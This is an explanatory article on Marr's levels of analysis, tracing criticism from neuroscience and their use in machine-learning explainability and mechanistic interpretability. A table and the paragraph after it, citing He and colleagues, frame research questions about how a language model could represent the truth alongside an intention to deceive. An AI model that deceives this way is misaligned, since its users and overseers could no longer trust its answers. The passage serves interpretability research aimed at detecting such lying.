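# Marr's three levels of analysis in interpretability research

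## Marr's three levels and the objections raised in neuroscience

Marr's three levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as a brain, a cash register or a computer program. In this scheme, a full explanation covers the problem the system solves and why it solves that problem, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the scheme in the 1970s in his work on human and machine vision. Its best-known statement is the first chapter of his book *Vision*, published in 1982, after his death.

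Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have used and debated the levels ever since. Machine-learning researchers began using them around 2020. More recently, the levels have entered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained neural network's internals how the network produces its behaviour. A finding in that field may concern what a network computes, how it computes it, or which of its parts carry out the computation, and evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Marr's scheme is a way to distinguish these claims. Its usefulness depends partly on how well it withstands criticism from neuroscience, where researchers have tried it for longest.

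### Three levels in a cash register

Marr (1982) explains the levels using a supermarket cash register. The *computational level* is a description of which problem a system solves, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and why that mapping suits its setting. A cash register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The properties of addition are the same in any notation and on any machine.

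Marr explains why a cash register adds rather than multiplies by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with an item should cost the same as the item alone (the rule for zero). The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total (commutativity), nor should dividing them into two piles and paying for each separately (associativity). Buying an item and returning it should leave a total of zero (inverses). Multiplication fails because a single free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. Marr held that these rules together define addition, but a register that returned to zero after 99 would also satisfy all four. The further expectation that any number of one-penny items should cost that number of pence rules out such a register.

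The *algorithmic level* covers the representations a system uses and the steps by which it turns input into output. Marr defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and hard to spot in binary, while the reverse is true for powers of two. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits and the method children learn at school. To add 37 and 45, a register adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, for a total of 82. Those steps would not work on XXXVII and XLV, so the choice of algorithm depends heavily on the representation.

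The *implementation level* covers the parts that carry out the algorithm, such as the gears in an old cash register or the wires and transistors in a newer one. A child who adds from right to left with pencil and paper may be following the same algorithm as the register, but with quite different parts. Marr's oddest example is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

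### Why one level does not fix the next

Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and many devices can run the same algorithm. Algorithms for the same task differ in speed, in how well they tolerate slightly wrong data, and in whether they work one step at a time or on many things at once. The available hardware affects which is practical. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives an earlier example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Its mathematical theory doesn't depend on how it is computed. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform algorithm, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical method. Both would get the same transform.

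*From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) distinguishes four levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms the algorithm relies on (such as adders and memories), and the hardware that realises those mechanisms (such as transistors and synapses). Marr's later book *Vision* groups mechanisms and hardware together as implementation.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", so evidence about one may reveal little about another. A cash register that always gives the right total could be working in decimal or in binary. Errors are more informative, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. Marr relied on this in his work with Poggio on how the brain might match the images from the two eyes. They proposed one algorithm in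 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first and uses something roughly like the second, but their theory of the problem stayed the same.

The looseness also means that some phenomena need explanation at only one or two levels. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb has a mainly physical explanation. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing fits two equally plausible solid shapes.

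### Starting from the problem

Marr thought that researchers should begin at the top, with the computational level, because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it. He thought that neurons alone could no more explain perception than feathers alone could explain how birds fly, because the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He similarly complained that artificial intelligence researchers of his day too often mistook a program that performed a task for a theory of the task. Often the only way to find out whether such a program would handle a new case was to run it.

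Marr's readers disagree about what belongs at the top level. Many treat it as a statement of the task, or as the mathematical function that the system computes, and leave all the explaining to the lower levels. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir (2015) say that this omits half of what Marr intended. They think the computational level states what a system computes and also why its environment calls for that computation. Their example is a group of cells in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. The cells receive signals that encode the eye's velocity and produce signals that encode its position, so they compute a mathematical integral, summing velocity over time. The reason they need to integrate lies outside the brainstem, in the eye itself, because the distance that an eye travels is the integral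 of its velocity. A circuit that computed something else, such as a factorisation, would send the eye to the wrong place.

The matching problem in stereo vision shows how important the *why* can be. Suppose that each eye registers four dots. Of the 16 possible pairings of a left dot with a right dot, only four are correct. Shagrir and Bechtel explain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that Marr and Poggio narrowed the choice with two conditions. Each dot may match at most one dot in the other image, and disparity, the offset between matched dots, should vary smoothly almost everywhere. The justification for these conditions comes from the physical world, not from the images. A point on a surface is in one place at a time, and matter comes in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same computation would not find the right matches,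 however well the neurons performed it, and studying the neurons alone would not reveal this.

### Pillow's objections and the replies

Jonathan Pillow, a neuroscientist at Princeton, and Máté Lengyel of Cambridge debated the value of the levels at a University of Cambridge meeting on Marr's work, then published opposing articles in *The Journal of Physiology*. Lengyel took Marr's side. According to *Blueprints of the Mind*, an online text from the University of Basel, he argues for a pluralistic approach that extends Marr's original insight to present-day computational neuroscience. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) grants that the levels have some value and that Marr's book did much for theoretical work on vision, but he considers the levels overrated. Bechtel and Shagrir had already answered much similar criticism from others.

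Pillow objects that the scheme favours the computational level. He observes that people who open a talk with Marr almost always go on to recommend a computational approach and rarely talk about anatomy or biophysics. He also thinks that Marr's advice worked for easy problems but was wrong for hard ones. For example, in 1948 L. A. Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence of such a circuit. But the problem of object recognition is difficult even to state usefully, and the algorithms Marr's approach led him to proved to be dead ends in computer vision. Programs that learn from large datasets overtook them. Meanwhile, experimenters who started from data made basic discoveries that no analysis of the task had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves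 around.

Others have worried that claims at the top level are too easy to protect from contrary evidence. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, points out that when an account that treats some behaviour as optimal fails, researchers can change the assumed goal or environment until the account fits. *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a critique of the idea that brains work by probabilistic inference, calls appeals to Marr's framework in the Bayesian literature a "rhetorical escape hatch".

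Shagrir and Bechtel concede much of this. They describe Marr's own practice as almost an armchair one, and argue that finding out what problem a system faces takes experiments too. One experiment they cite varied the width of doorways and showed that the light reaching a walker's eyes carries information about whether the walker can go straight through or must turn sideways. They add that work on mechanisms often changes how the problem is stated. After Marr's death, neuroscientists found that visual processing divides into two streams, one concerned with what an object is and the other with where it is or what a person could do with it, so "vision" turned out to be at least two problems. This reply gives up Marr's order of research but keeps his top level. That seems reasonable, because the failure of his theory of vision counts against starting from the armchair, but not against distinguishing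 what a system computes, and why, from how it does so.

Pillow also objects that the levels cannot be separated in brains. In computer science, it is easy to separate the problem of sorting a list from the algorithms that sort it, and an algorithm from the chip that runs it. But Pillow quotes the vision scientist Tony Movshon as saying that for anyone who believes "the connection is the computation", Marr's advice is absolutely wrong. Deep learning raises the same difficulty, since an artificial network's architecture and training rule often determine what it can compute. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes the related point that not every algorithm runs on every machine, so nobody can settle on an algorithm without learning a good deal about the machine's parts.

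Marr would have accepted that last point. He noted that connections in a brain outnumber cells by about ten thousand to one, because biological wiring takes few resources, and that this leaves more scope for parallel algorithms than a conventional computer offers. Bechtel and Shagrir build on such cases. Researchers can rule out algorithms that would not work in the environment or that the parts could not run. These are *mutual constraints*, in which a finding at one level rules out explanations at another. The levels can still explain different things. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of a loop in which two components inhibit each other. In computer models of such loops in cells, the loop acts as a switch over a broad range of settings. It needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has fallen much lower. The arrangement explains this behavior for any components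 that inhibit each other in the required way.

Love's own work shows how findings can pass between levels. He and his colleagues fitted a model of category learning to people's choices in an experiment, then used two of the model's internal quantities, its recognition of an item and its correction of errors, to interpret brain scans. Both quantities tracked activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Love concludes that such bridging puts the need for Marr's distinctions in doubt, but the opposite conclusion is at least as reasonable. The scans could support the model's algorithm only because the algorithm was a separate claim that they might have contradicted.

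Pillow also calls the number of levels arbitrary. Neuroscientists often model brain circuits with recurrent neural networks, in which activity feeds back into the network over time. In his view, these networks could belong to any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem. Others have proposed two, four or more levels. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, placed learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. He reasoned that someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognise objects can build one without understanding the algorithm it ends up with, and that a description of the learning might even be deeper than a description of that algorithm. He also admitted that any complete list of levels is arbitrary.

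Pillow is right about the exact count, then, and Marr claimed little more for the number than that it was "perhaps most useful". Yet the colleagues' comments that Poggio printed with his proposal suggest that learning does not belong on the same list. Joel Leibo could not see how to add it without radically changing what "level" means. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so that a learning process and the system it produces need separate explanations, each at all three levels. This distinction is useful for artificial networks because the function a network ends up computing can differ from the objective it was trained on.

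Bechtel and Shagrir would also say that Marr's levels of analysis are kinds of question, and that critics often confuse them with layers of parts within parts. A brain has areas made of networks made of neurons, and a researcher can ask what any of these computes, how, and with what components. The puzzle about recurrent networks then looks less serious, since the levels need only classify claims about a network, not the networks themselves. The claim that a network tracks position by summing velocity is computational. The claim that it stores the position as a pattern of activity, and shifts the pattern with each new input, is algorithmic. A list of the units and connections that hold the pattern belongs to the implementation level.

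A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which ordinarily then stay the same for every input. The numbers the units produce are *activations*, which change with each input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a sentence. It often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many units rather than a single unit. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. To find out which parts matter, researchers often use *activation patching*, in which they replace an internal value with the value from a run on another input and see whether the output changes.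 For example, a language model might complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries information the model uses to name the city.

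## The levels applied to machine learning systems, 2019 to 2020

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) used Marr's levels to work out what different people need when they ask for an explanation of a machine-learning system. Developers choose a system's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but training sets its weights, so even they may not know how it reaches its outputs. Zednik adopted the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything relevant to explaining it. The same system can therefore be opaque to a customer and transparent to an engineer, and the two may need different explanations.

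### Who asks what, why, how and where

Zednik's example is software that a bank uses to assess loan applications. It learned from past customers' records how details such as income, age and address relate to repayment, and it gives each new applicant a risk score. Zednik divides Marr's three levels into four questions and matches each with the people who most need an answer.

| Question | Marr's level | Who mainly asks it | In the loan example |
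|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | Staff who enter data and read off results | Which score comes out for which entries |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Staff who decide on loans, regulators, applicants, past customers | Which facts about people the score reflects |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | Software engineers | Which intermediate categories the software computes |
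| Where does it do it? | Implementation | Hardware engineers | Which physical components hold and process the data |

A bank teller needs to know that the software takes a date of birth as year, month and day, and that it outputs a number. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the software has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Zednik treats the *what* as a function from the system's input states to its output states. To answer the *why*, an investigator has to show that this function matches some regularity in the world, such as a relation between people's incomes and their repayments. That requires looking at the bank's customers as well as its software.

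This *why* differs a little from Marr's. In his cash register example, shoppers' expectations of a bill justify the use of addition. But a trained system may match a regularity that doesn't justify its behaviour, perhaps because the regularity held only in the training data or because the law forbids using it.

To illustrate the *how*, Zednik imagines that the loan software combines its inputs into categories that resemble character traits. It might class someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, and therefore as a risk. An engineer who wanted to correct this would do better to look for the category than to adjust single weights, because the effect of changing one weight is hard to predict. The *where* concerns physical hardware, which matters to engineers choosing or repairing chips and to investigators recovering data after a self-driving car crashes. Customers may care too,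 because privacy law depends on the country where a company stores their data.

In his first draft, Zednik called the scheme a recipe and mostly predicted which explanations people were likely to seek. The later version is about the explanations they *should* seek to do their jobs. In the draft, he also took the European Union's data protection regulation to give loan applicants a right to know which factors led to a decision, but in the later version he writes only that it may. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that matching explanations to what people need to know is still too narrow, because such a framework must also account for social and normative values.

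### What three techniques can answer

Zednik then asks which of the four questions existing techniques can answer. An *input heatmap* colours the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. One method for making heatmaps works backwards from a network's output, layer by layer, dividing responsibility among the units until it reaches the individual pixels. In Zednik's view, a heatmap gives a detailed answer to *what*, and it can also answer *why* if the highlighted pixels look like something recognisable. When a network reads a handwritten 2 and the highlighted pixels form a 2, the network is evidently responding to the digit. He contrasts this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs, in which case a heatmap would presumably have highlighted the clouds.

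Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real case of this kind. Heatmaps for an image classifier that recognised horses well often highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less likely to label the picture "horse", and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

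Those alterations provided the stronger evidence. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that other researchers had based on heatmaps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. It also tested a popular claim about Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Heatmaps often highlight a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for such tunnels. But when Atrey and her colleagues moved the tunnel or mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not change to match. Heatmaps are thus a good source of guesses about *why*, but Zednik's criterion, that the highlighted region should look like something, is too weak to confirm them.

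Zednik considers two techniques for answering the *how* question. One is to look for *feature detectors*, units in a network that respond reliably to a feature, are nearly the only units that do, and affect the output. He cites Bau and colleagues, who found units associated with trees in networks that generate pictures of churches. They could remove or add trees by switching those units off or on. If a feature depends on a few units, and the network runs on chips built to mirror its structure, this finding may also show *where* the processing happens.

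*Diagnostic classification* can work even when a network spreads information over many units, as networks often do. Researchers train a second network to read a particular quantity from the activations of the first. Hupkes and colleagues used the technique on networks that evaluate sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network that finishes each bracket before using its result should hold −1 after reading the 3, while one that keeps a running total and flips signs as needed should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The activations fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that the researcher must already have candidate procedures in mind, and that the classifier offers no obvious way to change what the network does. It may therefore detect information that the network holds but does not use.

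### Hamrick and Mohamed on circular debates

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind, an AI company, propose that researchers state which of Marr's levels a claim concerns. They thought that arguments about deep learning, such as whether it can be "symbolic" or whether it is enough for general intelligence, were making no progress because researchers started from different assumptions. Two linguists, for instance, may disagree about grammar because one thinks language exists to structure thought and the other thinks it exists for communication.

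The most detailed of their four cases is DQN, or deep Q-network, a DeepMind method from 2015 for training agents to play Atari games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible, given what is on the screen. The *Bellman equation* expresses this goal mathematically. In its standard form it is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, E is an average over possible outcomes, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. The last term is the value of the best action a′ available in the next situation, s′.

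At the algorithmic level, DQN uses *Q-learning*, which repeatedly adjusts its estimates to bring them closer to satisfying this equation. Suppose that γ is 0.9, an action earns 1 point, and the best next action has an estimated value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so if the current estimate is 8, Q-learning raises it. An alternative called SARSA uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that value is only 5, the target is 5.5 and the estimate falls.

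Hamrick and Mohamed assign the software to the implementation level. The software includes the neural network that estimates the values, its training settings, a store of past experience that the agent keeps learning from, and a second copy of the network that keeps the targets steady. They would also place the question of how to spread the work over several machines at this level. Their implementation level is therefore broader than Zednik's, which covers only hardware.

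### Two complaints about a paddle

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, had argued that people read too much into such agents. A widely shared video credited DeepMind's system with realising that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best way to win at Breakout. Marcus replied that the system doesn't understand what a tunnel or a wall is, and that it was misleading to credit such systems with concepts like "wall" or "paddle". He cited tests in which researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. A newer DeepMind agent, trained on the ordinary game, failed on these versions.

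Hamrick and Mohamed argue that the criticism that DQN does not understand objects could be either of two complaints. The first is about the goal. DQN's objective is to score points, and nothing in it requires the agent to learn about objects. A critic who wants an agent that understands paddles should add discovering objects to the objective, and whether the agent uses deep learning is irrelevant. The second complaint is about the network. DQN uses a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns all over an image and represents them as activations spread across many units. This may be a poor way to represent separate objects that can combine in new ways, and the remedy would be a different kind of network. Replying that DQN was only meant to score points answers only the first complaint.

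Later evidence gives some support to the complaint about the network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier, such as stopping the traffic on a road that a chicken has to cross. Every kind of agent did worse overall. Architecture mattered more than the learning algorithm, and performance dropped least, by about 20 per cent, in agents that work from the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The experiment did not compare agents trained for different goals, so it provides little evidence about the other complaint.

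### Vision, route planning and hospital records

In the second case, Hamrick and Mohamed "zoom" in on DQN's convolutional network and apply all three levels again. The network's goal is to turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when objects shift position. Convolution is one algorithm for this, and other architectures are alternatives. The implementation is the processors that run the algorithm. They recommend this exercise to check whether a component suits the larger system. For example, a description that ignores position may help to classify an object but not to locate it.

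Hamrick and Mohamed's third case is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once. The time exact methods take can grow exponentially with the number of cities, so a designer might change the goal to finding a nearly shortest route quickly. At the algorithmic level, the designer could translate the problem into another well-studied problem or search through routes using rules of thumb. At the implementation level, they say, a programmer can write those rules by hand or train a neural network to supply them. A symbolic search can thus contain learned parts, and they conclude that "symbolic or deep learning?" is often the wrong question.

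The last case is a system that uses hospital records to warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Its goal is to improve patients' outcomes, which raises the question of how early an alert must come to be useful. The algorithmic level includes how to encode the data. For example, grouping measurements into six-hour blocks affects every later prediction. The implementation level covers security, encryption and how staff behave once the system is running. Bias may come from constraints in clinical practice, which belong to the computational level, or from the way developers encoded the data. Staff who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them. The hospital could respond by reconsidering how alerts fit into its care or by filtering them.

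### Is disagreement about the levels useful?

Hamrick and Mohamed offer Marr's levels as a starting point and do not claim that they are complete. They considered splitting the algorithmic level in two, as in Marr's earlier four-level version with Poggio, and they mention Poggio's proposal to add learning. They also concede that the levels leave out the social setting in which people use computing systems, and that an ideal framework would have to include it. Four years later, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) described Marr's ideas as still "far from commonplace" in machine learning.

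They also expect readers to dispute some of their classifications, and call this "a desired outcome" because it brings hidden assumptions into the open. Their own vision example bears this out. Once they have written down that DQN's visual component should ignore position, a reader can object that a Breakout player has to know where the ball is. (Convolution alone doesn't discard this information, because when the ball moves across the image, the network's response to it moves too.)

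Other disagreements are only about names. The convolutional network belongs to the implementation level in the analysis of DQN and to the algorithmic level in the analysis of vision. Both placements are reasonable for the system described, and nobody would test the network differently because of the label. The travelling salesman case is less clearly about names, because a learned rule of thumb can make the search try different routes in a different order, which by Marr's standard makes it a different algorithm. Someone who assigns the rule to the implementation level might compare only running speed and overlook the change in the search. The defence holds where the two sides would look for different evidence or propose different remedies, as they would over the paddle. But if every disagreement counts as a success, it is hard to see what would count against the scheme.

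The levels also do not guarantee that an analysis will reveal the important assumption. Marcus's evidence was about what trained agents had learned, but both of Hamrick and Mohamed's versions of his complaint are about choices that designers make before training. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, objected that the DQN analysis describes the learning process rather than the trained network. Zednik had already warned, in a footnote, against confusing the program a system runs with the algorithm that trained it.

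Agents trained to play the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, show why the difference matters. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work on these agents by Delfosse and colleagues. Heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. But the agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball up and down. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse.

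## The levels applied to trained networks, 2024 to 2026

The researchers who trained the Pong agents knew the agents' objective, learning algorithm and architecture, but they couldn't tell from these that the agents were following the opponent's paddle. Davies and Khakzar's objection to the DQN analysis therefore applies to any trained network. A description of how engineers trained a network doesn't specify what it represents or what procedure it follows. Applying the levels to the finished network helps only if someone has interpreted it first. Without interpretation, its "representations" are just its activations, and its "algorithm" is the *forward pass*, the series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. This description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

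Davies and Khakzar distinguish two kinds of interpretation, both at Marr's algorithmic level. *Semantic interpretation* is the study of which properties a network represents and uses, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. *Algorithmic interpretation* is the study of the operations it performs on those representations, such as how it selects a matching verb. They compare the shift towards such work to psychology's shift around 1960 from explaining behaviour purely by stimulus and response to studying mental representations.

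Semantic interpretation is difficult partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't read features off units one at a time. Many instead look for features with *probes* (the diagnostic classifiers that Zednik discussed). A simple probe may miss a property that the network encodes in a complicated way. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of systems that caption pictures by attaching a language model to a fixed image network. One could call the language model a probe, but its success would not show that the image network can write captions.

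### Factual recall at four levels

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, show what a full explanation of a trained network might look like. Their example is factual recall, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They use Marr and Poggio's earlier four-level scheme, which has a separate level for the basic operations that an algorithm relies on.

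At the computational level, they distinguish a behaviour from the *capacity* behind it, the general ability that is supposed to explain the behaviour. Producing "Paris" once is a behaviour. To define the capacity, they write a fact as a triple (S, R, A) of subject, relation and attribute, here (France, capital, Paris). A fact domain D is a set of such triples, for example the facts of political geography. The problem is then:

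- Input: an incomplete triple (S, R, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the missing attribute of some fact in D.
- Output: a completed triple that belongs to D.

This definition settles some questions that the phrase "factual recall" leaves vague. For example, a country with two capitals has two correct answers. The definition also leaves out the reverse question, which country has Paris as its capital, so a model could have this capacity and still fail to answer that question. Vilas and colleagues say that a setting where people expect truthful information, such as a chatbot's conversations, encourages the capacity to emerge.

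Their candidate algorithm, adapted from work by Chughtai and colleagues, gives every word in a vocabulary a score. It raises the scores of words associated with the subject, then those associated with the relation, then those associated with the two together. It adds up the scores and returns the word with the highest total. Suppose the subject is "France", the relation is "capital", and the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Rome" and "wine". "France" might add 2 to "Paris" and 2 to "wine", while "capital" might add 2 to "Paris" and 2 to "Rome". Either set of scores alone would leave "Paris" tied with another word, but adding them puts "Paris" first. The pair might add 1 more to "Paris", making the totals 5 for "Paris" and 2 each for "Rome" and "wine".

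A *key-value memory* is the basic operation that could raise these scores. Each key is a vector, or list of numbers, that detects a pattern in the input. It is paired with a value, another vector that supplies information associated with that pattern. For example, a key that detects "France" could have a value that favours "Paris" and "wine".

The implementation level concerns which parts of the network act as keys and values. Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each word's activations separately. An MLP layer has two main sets of weights, the first of which can serve as keys and the second as values. Earlier studies had found key-value memories in both kinds of layer, so Vilas and colleagues treat both as candidates.

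They admit that their levels are not equally distinct. Computer science separates a problem from an algorithm that solves it, but it describes algorithms and basic operations in much the same terms. A step counts as basic if there is evidence that the network uses it as a building block. Their factual recall example is only an illustration, since they report no new experiment on it.

### Finding a part and explaining what it does

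Activation patching can show that some layer affects whether a model answers "Paris". Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies stop there and call the result a mechanism. They use a definition from the philosophy of science in which a mechanism consists of parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised to produce the result, so a study that only locates a part leaves out most of the mechanism.

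The omission can mislead people who want to change a model. Vilas and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who found that locating the layers that carry a fact in a GPT model did not guarantee that changing them would edit the fact successfully. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers might have assigned the layers a more accurate role by first working out the steps of recall. This is a guess, but neuroscience has a precedent. Researchers had long known which brain areas take part in understanding speech, but they made progress on what each area does only after proposing the steps that the task requires.

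This is an example of mutual constraints between levels. Lower levels can also constrain higher ones. For example, if someone defined a capacity that required solving a particular problem, a proof that no transformer can compute a solution would rule out the definition. When researchers revise their account at one level, Vilas and colleagues want them to check it again at the others.

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers prefer to start at the bottom, breaking a network into small pieces, studying each, and building up to an explanation "without a priori theories", as Chris Olah, a founder of the field, put it. Vilas and colleagues reply that this approach also has assumptions, because researchers must choose which pieces, inputs and behaviours to study. Neuroscience gives them some support, since researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*,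 and the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Vilas and colleagues do not recommend working only from the top either, and think both approaches have promised too much.

They also ask for *severe tests*, ones that a wrong explanation would probably fail. Suppose the hypothesis is that MLP layers in the middle of a model look up facts about the subject in a key-value memory. Patching those layers to see whether the answer changes is a weak test, because the answer would also change if the layers only passed along a fact that earlier layers had found. The hypothesis also makes a more specific prediction: in the trained model but not in an untrained one, some key vectors should respond strongly to the subject's name, and the matching values should raise the scores of its attributes. Researchers can also try their method on a system whose workings they already know, to see whether it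 ever rejects a false explanation.

The last requirement is *invariance*. If factual recall is one capacity, the same mechanism should explain it for both geography and literature, and ideally in larger models or models trained from different random starting weights. The mechanism should also explain failures. A model may miss a fact because it never learned it or because the question is worded unusually. These failures presumably have different causes, which a good account would distinguish.

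### Naming the level of a claim

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues accept that one study can rarely cover every level, and advise researchers to state which level their main claim concerns. They illustrate this with three claims about grammar, and separately list questions about deception.

| Level | Sample claim about grammar | Questions about deception |
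|---|---|---|
| Computational | The model can complete sentences grammatically | What function does deception serve in the model's behaviour? What counts as lying, and when could a model do it? |
| Algorithmic | The model finds the subject, identifies whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb form | How does the model represent the truth and an intention to deceive, and how do these combine to determine its answer? |
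| Implementation | A particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural | Which circuits carry this out, and are they in one place or spread through the network? |

The grammar claims need different evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes a common test of the first claim, in which researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet". A model that prefers "are" passes, but it may not have used the three steps in the table. Finding neurons that encode the subject's number would not show that it used those steps either, because the model might not use those neurons to choose the verb.

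For deception, the levels depend on each other more closely. A model that gives a false answer because it has the fact wrong is not lying in the ordinary sense. To separate lies from mistakes, researchers have to look for a representation of the truth alongside the false answer. Without a definition of lying, they would not know to look for it, and could easily find a circuit for false statements of every kind. He et al. think that most earlier interpretability research dealt with implementation, and that the computational level, which they call "perhaps primary", remained underexplored.

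### Predicting errors from the training objective

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) base their computational-level analysis on the training objective. Engineers may not understand what happens inside a language model, but they know they trained it mainly to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Ku and colleagues treat this task as the problem the model solves, and use it to predict where the model will make mistakes.

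Their main example comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* ("autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction). A model that has learned to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. The reasoning is Bayesian:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

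The last term is the probability of the answer before anyone sees the question. If a model could work out the answer with certainty, this term would make no difference. But suppose a model has counted the letters in a list imperfectly, and its evidence favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If 30 is ten times as common in text as 29, 30 is the more probable answer by ten to three.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made errors of this kind. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Task difficulty cannot explain this gap, because counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

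Ku and colleagues also compare models with ideal standards, much as Marr compared a cash register with the rules of addition. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates broke rules like this systematically, in ways that resembled people's errors. The comparison is useful, but its standard comes from probability theory, not from the training objective. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that learned to predict what people write to be more consistent than they are.

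### Do later models still show the effect?

The most recent direct test appears to be in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024). The paper examined o1-preview, an OpenAI model given extra training in working through problems step by step before answering. The model did better than earlier models on many of the tests but still showed the effect. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On all four tasks in this part of the study, it also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

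The researchers separately compared common tasks with rare versions of them, and o1-preview did about equally well on both unless they made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, it sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order.

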